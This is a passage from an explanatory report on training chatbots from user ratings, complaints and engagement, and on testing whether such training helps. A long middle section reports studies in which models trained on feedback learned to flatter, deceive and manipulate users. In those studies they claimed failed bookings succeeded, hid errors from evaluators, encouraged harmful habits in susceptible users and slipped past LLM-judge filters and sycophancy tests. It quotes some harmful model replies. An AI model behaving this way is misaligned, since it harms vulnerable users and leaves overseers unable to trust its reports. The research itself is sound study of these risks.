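Some WildChat users praised compliance with improper requests, so a developer could ignore praise and train only on complaints. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

But people who want agreement may also complain when they don't get it. Suppose 100 people who treated a friend badly ask a chatbot for its opinion. If frank replies would draw 30 complaints and flattering ones only 5, training on complaints alone still favours flattery. Such training no longer rewards the model for pleasing people, but it still penalises replies that displease them. As the earlier example of unwelcome answers showed, this can penalise correct replies almost as often as wrong ones.

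The developer can check a complaint about a wrong date, but someone who complains about advice on a quarrel rarely points to anything so definite. The developer could still use such complaints to choose which conversations a trained reviewer should read, without treating them as proof that the advice was bad.

### Ratings before and after people act

Cheng and colleagues chose what their chatbots would say, whereas Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations that people had started themselves with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, decide for them whether their partner is a bad person, or write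 a break-up message that they send unchanged.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from none to severe, and in a validation test more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had a severe potential for false beliefs, usually because Claude agreed with what the user already thought and seldom because it invented a falsehood.

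The researchers then graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it wasn't simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, the share of thumbs-ups was well below average if users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but still above average if they had come to believe something false.

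Part of that contrast follows from how the researchers identified harm. They often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". People who express regret are likely to give low ratings. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because most of these users kept their beliefs. A user who now believes that colleagues are spying on them may be grateful for the help, whereas someone whose ex-partner blocks them after a badly judged message can see that the advice failed.

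These comparisons don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People also choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic says the sample probably contains too many that were notably helpful or notably bad. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so it may reflect something other than the advice.

### Replies that keep people talking

Developers can also skip ratings and measure whether people keep using the product. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried this with BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot for social conversation, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million of its messages, and the users' replies to them, from August 2022 to January 2023.

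They trained small models to predict how a user would react to a message. BlenderBot wrote 20 possible replies at each turn, and one of these models picked the reply with the best predicted reaction. BlenderBot's weights didn't change. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 Turbo checked them for undesirable features. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new replies won minus the percentage they lost.

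| Reaction used to choose replies | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| User sounds joyful and writes at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

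Choosing replies by whether the user would answer at all made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and crowdworkers didn't prefer the result. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into writing back. Choosing for answers of at least 20 words gave the largest lead in crowdworkers' preferences but also more unfriendly replies. People may write a long answer because they are interested or because they are angry.

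The signal that combined joy and length cut the share of controversial replies from 17 to 8.5 per cent, but it slightly increased the share of insincere replies and raised the share of off-topic questions from 3 to 8 per cent. Pang and colleagues add that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Rewarding an assistant that gives advice for joyful reactions would have much the same weakness as rewarding it for thumbs-ups, because people enjoy hearing that they were right.

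Return visits cover a longer period than a single reaction does. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

But flattery may also bring people back. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment and live chat, participants' stated willingness to return was 13 per cent higher when the model agreed with them. Sharma and colleagues also describe users who consulted Claude before almost every action, even whether to shower or eat first. A developer who measured satisfaction by return visits would count these people among its most satisfied users. To measure long-term satisfaction, the developer would have to learn how the advice turned out.

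### Asking again once the outcome is known

When users rate advice before acting on it, they are predicting how well it will turn out. They base that prediction partly on what the chatbot tells them, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared training on these early ratings with training on ratings given after the rater knew the outcome.

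Their main test was a shopping assistant that helps a customer choose between three products. The customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the specifications. The researchers calculated how much the customer really benefited:

- buying nothing scores 0
- buying a product without the feature scores −1
- buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

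Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television costs $800 therefore scores 0.8.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and judged pairs of conversations. When it judged them before learning whether the purchase met the customer's need, training raised satisfaction but made the real benefit negative. In one conversation, the trained assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer learned the outcome before judging, satisfaction and real benefit both rose.

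A simple calculation shows why early ratings reward the lie. Suppose that it makes the customer 95 per cent sure that a television is suitable, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1. The customer then expects a benefit of

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

An honest assistant would say that none of the televisions has 8K resolution, and the customer would buy nothing, which scores 0. The lie looks better by 0.90 before the outcome is known, but it then scores −1, which is 1 point worse than the honest answer.

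Training can use simulated outcomes, even if the simulation is imperfect. If it wrongly shows the television to be suitable one time in five, lying gets an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is still worse than 0. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors give the assistant no reason to lie, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant could still learn to recommend products that the simulation consistently overrates.

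The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, who each used one version in an invented shopping task. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on early ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
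|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost the same first ratings, although one was leading many people to buy the wrong product. Its first ratings did not correlate significantly with real benefit. A developer who ran an A/B test on first ratings would have found no reason to prefer the honest version.

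Shopping for a television suits this method well because the researchers gave each participant a clear requirement, which a product either met or didn't. Advice about a quarrel may never produce such a clear result. People who have become more certain that they were right, or who still hold a false belief that the chatbot encouraged, could rate it just as highly a month later. Delayed ratings can correct for early optimism only if something happens in the meantime to show people that they were wrong.

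Real delayed ratings would also be hard to collect. Many people wouldn't answer a question about last month's advice, and those who did might be rating a version of the model that the developer had already replaced. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait, but simulating how an angry letter affects a friendship is much harder than looking up a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages and complicated causes will need more adaptable simulations.

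### Checking truth separately

If users can't see an error, the developer needs another way to find it. An expert or an LLM judge with access to reliable sources can check the factual claims in a reply, whatever the user thought of it.

If training adds the score from this check to the approval score, enough approval can make up for a false statement, as it let the flattering reply overtake the frank one in the example about leaving a job. The developer can prevent this by giving no reward to any reply that fails the check and using approval only to choose between replies that pass. Users' reactions can still influence things like length and tone. But the check has to be thorough, because training would otherwise favour any false claims that users like and the check misses.

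Much flattery contains no false claim, so fact-checking won't catch it. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". To judge such a reply, the developer needs some standard of good advice. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of a Reddit community, and acknowledge that these may reflect the norms and biases of a particular population.

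A general reward for good behaviour may not be enough to prevent disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the reward model pick the best answer from larger and larger groups. If the reward model had opposed disempowering replies, it should have picked them less often as the groups grew, but their share hardly changed. The reward model therefore didn't show the strong preference for such replies that users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to reduce them either. The LLM judge that classified the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

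The sycophancy score that OpenAI used for GPT-5 targets the problem more directly. But a model could also lower such a score by disagreeing with everyone, including people who are right. The developer should therefore reward agreement in examples where the user is right and disagreement in examples where the user is wrong.

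## When a model learns to manipulate the people who rate it

A user's rating depends on what they see, believe and feel, as well as on how well the model served them. A model can therefore earn a higher reward by serving users better or by changing what they see, believe or feel. For example, if a chatbot tries to book a table and the booking software fails, the user may give it a low rating for honestly reporting the failure but a high one for falsely saying the table is booked.

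A model can learn to deceive people without planning to. Its replies vary at random, so it may occasionally report a success that never happened. If users rate those replies highly, training makes them more common. This is feedback gaming, a form of reward hacking in which the model influences or deceives the person giving feedback. Composer's broken tool calls were a different kind of reward hacking, because they exploited how Cursor processed its data rather than its users' judgement.

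### Training on the ratings of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on user ratings would teach it to game them. They set up four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs | To encourage them |
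| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as if users had pressed thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had pressed thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, then used the updated model for the next round.

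Llama 3 8B, the model used, already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and wrote, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

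In the booking conversations, users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to invent a successful booking, keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The researchers first used a method that only imitates the best-rated replies. It gave similar results but seemed slower and less reliable, so they switched to KTO.

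### Finding the users who reward harmful replies

Many people in real therapy-like conversations would prefer difficult but useful advice to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other users rated such replies poorly, and their profiles described them as independent.

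Even when only 2 per cent of users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An example with invented ratings shows why this raises the model's ratings.

| Model's behaviour | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
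| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

Treating the groups differently gives the highest average, but only 0.10 above the average for honesty. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement and could easily miss the harm to one user in fifty.

The way the researchers chose training examples may have made the pattern easier to learn. They kept only the top-rated 6.25 per cent of conversations as positive examples. If the gameable users gave the highest ratings, that 2 per cent of users could supply almost a third of those examples. Real thumbs-ups could have a similar effect if delighted users vote more often than mildly satisfied ones.

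The model could also identify gameable users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups' profiles. The model learned to encourage users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful.

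In another experiment, gameable users and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote later. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Some people whose ratings had never rewarded harmful advice would therefore receive it by mistake.

### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

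Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The scores of the therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users were no different from the original model's. Quiz questions don't involve failed bookings or users who want permission to gamble, so these tests gave the models little chance to show what they had learned. The behaviour did carry over to some other situations. For example, the model trained on advice conversations also lied about bookings.

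Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed participants' beliefs and decisions, including some decisions with real stakes. Such a test could still miss behaviour that appears only with certain users. Williams and colleagues argue that developers need to examine conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually can't obtain.

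The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by adding safety examples to every round of training. They took these from existing datasets of human preferences, labelling the preferred replies good and the others bad. Even when the safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations. But they improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those scores could have concluded that the problem was under control.

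Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini judged the conversations and removed those in which the model had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving this judge a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

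In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. It might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. With this kind of filter, the model still learns from any conversation that pleases the user and gets past the judge.

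The judge recognised harmful replies more reliably in the therapy and political conversations. But the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained, and its behaviour became more harmful than those examples.

Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it rarely stated openly hostile intentions and almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days that a small dose would help him keep his job. The researchers had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces a reply.

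### How far the simulation resembles real use

Williams and colleagues designed some of the feedback to be exploitable. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. Testing the method on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

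They also argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users rewards harmful behaviour. Users may reward it because they want validation, because they rate advice before its consequences appear, or because they can't see what the model did. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this in real use. Claude's users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions.

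That evidence doesn't show that a model could identify such users from their ratings. The simulated gameable users were consistent, and in the main experiment their profiles made them easy to recognise. Real users often leave no rating, change their minds, and differ in many ways unrelated to gameability. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have far more examples to learn from, but nobody has publicly tested whether 2 per cent of real users would be enough.

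Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They suggest the training could have contributed but have no direct evidence that it did. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is better documented, although OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of its new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

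Later work found a similar pattern with other audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between two messages, and the models learned to imitate the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

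El and Zou checked both models for five kinds of harmful content, including false product claims and disinformation. Nine of the ten combinations of model and content type got worse, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8 per cent to between 5.5 and 6.6.

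After training, the share of Qwen's product pitches containing false claims rose from 0.9 per cent to as much as 1.4 per cent, but simulated customers liked the new pitches hardly any better than the old ones. El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. Success with simulated customers therefore carried over to people, but the comparison doesn't show whether false claims persuaded them.

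### Paid evaluators and persuasive wrong answers

A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will score its reply, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person as it can with a user. But it can learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, such as a lack of time.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they were right.

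The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

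| Task | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

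Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this finding applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. Since the model often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the model could earn a reward mainly by sounding persuasive.

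They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, the full stories and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the model with the specialised reward model. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators also work with limited information, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

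The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF when the model and the reward model have the information they need. It is stronger evidence about situations in which neither does, and users, too, often lack the information to check an answer. The criticism also weakens the case for the simulated-user study, because Williams and colleagues had cited the experiment as evidence that similar effects occur with real people. Carroll, who co-led that study, is one of the critics. He and his co-authors still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already caused this in real products.

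### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Careful evaluators can also reward deception if they don't see everything the model did. For example, people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing all the web pages it used. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically.

In one example, an agent installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages. If one of the programs doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

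Suppose that the installation works half the time and that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and not trying 0. An agent that shows its errors then earns an average of

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1

An agent that hides them is really worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5. But if the evaluator thinks there is a probability *p* that a silent log conceals a failure, the agent appears to be worth

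0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5*p*) = 3 − 2.5*p*

This is more than 1 whenever *p* is below 0.8. An evaluator who is 70 per cent sure that the agent is hiding something would still reward it more for hiding errors than for showing them.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gets a higher reward by making evaluators overestimate its work. They call the opposite problem overjustification. If evaluators are too suspicious of a silent log, the agent may fill it with unnecessary detail to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

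They prove that if training on such feedback produces a worse agent than the best one possible, it must show at least one of these two problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that training has unlimited data. It rests on a simple relationship:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If evaluators rate an agent above the best possible one even though it is worse, they must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best one. The result also applies to DPO, because the problem comes from what evaluators can see rather than from the training method.

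A developer could try to correct for this by including the evaluator's beliefs in the calculation. In four small simulated tests, this led to the best behaviour three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. Standard training failed in all four. Developers don't know exactly what each evaluator believes, and even if they did, the feedback might not reveal the evaluators' preferences. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command to hide errors, so evaluators' choices can't show how much they would dislike its use.

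Developers could instead pay for some evaluations based on the complete record and combine them with cheaper ratings based on the log. The delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues tested could also help, since a traveller who arrived at the hotel and found no reservation would have good reason to lower the rating.

### Users who give bad feedback on purpose

Some users try to make a model worse. Researchers have shown that a single ordinary user's ratings can plant false claims in a model.

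Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of separating helpful users from "trolls". They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using about ten labels from each simulated user. Helpful users labelled every message correctly. In most tests, half the users were trolls, and the researchers varied how the trolls behaved.

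One defence checks each label separately. It trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the other labels, and removes those that differ from the predictions. Another defence first removes every user whose labels differ from the predictions too often, then removes the suspicious labels that remain. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages.

| Who supplied the labels | No defence | Check each label | Check users and labels | Remove all bad labels |
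|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half trolls, who get 80% of labels wrong | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half trolls, who call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half trolls, who send only subtly unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The last column is an ideal that a developer couldn't achieve in practice, because it requires knowing which labels are bad.

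A user's record helps identify trolls because one odd label may be an honest mistake, but eight out of ten are unlikely to be. Suppose the classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and a developer removes anyone who disagrees with it on at least five of ten messages. This would remove about one helper in 600 and 98 per cent of trolls who mislabel 80 per cent of their messages.

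The real test was harder because the classifier learned partly from the trolls' labels. With trolls of this kind, only 54 per cent of the labels the combined method removed were bad. Removing users completely, without checking the remaining labels, gave an error rate of 23 per cent, since even trolls supplied some correct labels.

Both defences did more harm than good against trolls who sent subtly unsafe messages and labelled them safe. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier learned the trolls' labels. Ju and colleagues think this kind of trolling could well occur in practice.

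They also examined messages from people who had used BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of the messages to be poor quality, and 42 per cent of those to be rude or inappropriate. Once again, considering a user's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. The researchers didn't test learning from users over many rounds, where errors left by one round could affect the next.

These defences could also exclude honest people with unusual standards. An expert who keeps correcting a common mistake may disagree with the classifier as often as a troll does, so a developer should have someone check a sample of the rejected users. Judging users by their records also requires the developer to link each person's ratings together. A developer that separates rated conversations from user IDs, as Anthropic does, would have to check for trolls first.

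## Testing whether the model improved

After training a model on user reactions, a developer needs to know whether it improved and whether the reactions were the reason. A newer model may answer an old request better even if it never received the user's complaint about the earlier answer. Researchers disagree about whether the content of a complaint helps more than a fresh attempt at the request would.

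### Revising the reply or starting again

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat in which their detector had found a complaint. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new replies to each request, one from the request alone (the fresh attempt) and one from the request, the old reply and the complaint (the revision). A reward model then compared the replies, first with only the request in its prompt and then with the complaint added. The table shows how often the first reply in each pair won.

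| Comparison | LMSYS, request only | LMSYS, complaint added | WildChat, request only | WildChat, complaint added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt against old reply | 86% | 81% | 90% | 89% |
| Revision against old reply | 61% | 89% | 46% | 84% |
| Revision against fresh attempt | 19% | 48% | 9% | 44% |

Revisions naturally do badly when the reward model has only the request, because they contain things the user asked for later. But even with the complaint added, they did no better than fresh attempts on LMSYS and worse on WildChat. Fresh attempts also won 88 per cent of the time on randomly chosen requests, so most of the improvement came from using a better model. (Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, had written the old replies in about half of the LMSYS conversations.)

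However, the reward model never received the old reply. A complaint such as "that's too long" is hard to apply without knowing how long the reply was, so this test may undervalue revisions.

### Fine-tuning on the new replies

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, each time on 20,000 replies from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and to 500 requests from WildBench, where scores can be negative. The scores for the fine-tuned models are averages over five training runs.

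| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: fresh attempts, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: fresh attempts after complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: revisions | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: fresh attempts, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
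| WildChat: fresh attempts after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: revisions | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Compared with fresh attempts at the same requests, revisions raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases and made no difference in the fourth. They lowered the WildBench score in all four, and Vicuna ended up below its score before training. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints, instead of random ones, helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but hurt Mistral, and didn't help either model on WildBench. Training with KTO, which used praise and complaints only as labels, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

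Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training on failed replies may help with MT-Bench's easier questions but not WildBench's harder ones. Or the revisions may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which could make it follow clear instructions less closely. WildBench requests average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and usually state explicitly what the user wants.

The second explanation fits the way the training data pairs requests with replies. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the model learns to answer the original request with a vegan recipe. Liu and colleagues didn't remove such personal wishes from their data. The explanation also fits the results of Jin and colleagues, who found that training on complaints improved their model on users' own conversations but hardly at all on AlpacaEval.

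### The old reply can get in the way

A model revising a reply sees both the user's complaint and the earlier reply, while a model making a fresh attempt sees neither. The earlier reply alone can make the revision worse. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code that used one method of plotting data and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model carried over a setting from the old method and introduced a bug when its earlier reply was in the prompt, but wrote correct code without that reply.

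*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports the same problem in a model meant to infer what the user wanted. When this model read the assistant's earlier replies, the results could be worse than without the model, and telling it to ignore those replies didn't solve the problem.

To separate the effect of the old answer from that of the feedback, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gave small coding models up to eight retries at each of 378 programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

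| What the model received for a retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |

For the two smaller models, adding the failed program and a notice made success less likely, and adding the test output made no statistically significant difference. The models often reproduced almost the same program. The smallest model had solved 56.6 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, so feedback seems to add 12.2 points compared with not retrying, but it lowers the success rate by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts.

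Larger models seem to make better use of error messages. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared up to four repairs with five independent attempts on 164 programming problems. Repair solved more problems than independent attempts with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3 against 90.9 per cent) and Llama 4 Scout, the same number with Qwen3 32B, and fewer with Llama 3.1 8B. The repairs always used the model's most likely tokens, while the independent attempts were partly random, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

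Detailed, reliable feedback can help a great deal. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a second model, which could see the correct answer, write hints. With these hints, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Models still often failed to act on clear and accurate hints.

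Users seldom know the right answer, so their complaints will usually be less informative than such hints. A complaint that only marks an answer as wrong can still be useful if it is correct. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with messages such as "Let's try again" after wrong answers improved multi-turn accuracy by up to 14 per cent.

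### Planting errors and complaining about them

In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the model the old reply every time and varied only the complaint. They started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about mathematics and code, and answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then planted an error in each answer in four different ways:

- swapping a cause and its effect
- removing a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive users
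- replacing a name or number with a related but wrong one
- reversing a piece of logic, such as letting in everyone except administrators

This produced 2,000 faulty replies. Human annotators checked 64 of them and confirmed that 59 (92.2 per cent) were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint about each error. The researchers added 1,000 real complaints from user conversations, keeping only those that seemed to apply to everyone.

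Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revised the replies with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision fixed the problem.

| Cases and revising model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

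(The paper also gives figures of 42.7 and 77.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, without explaining the difference.) Gemini found most planted errors without help, so the complaint helped it less than it helped Qwen.

Vaguer complaints helped less. When the complaint identified the problem but not the solution, Gemini fixed 92.8 per cent of planted errors and Qwen 65.9 per cent. With a bare complaint such as "Wrong" or "Nope", they fixed 89.7 and 59.5 per cent. For swapped causes and effects, a bare complaint lowered Gemini's success from 84.8 to 79.6 per cent. This small drop could be chance, but a model that doesn't know what is wrong might also change something that was right.

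### When the judge prefers the uncorrected reply

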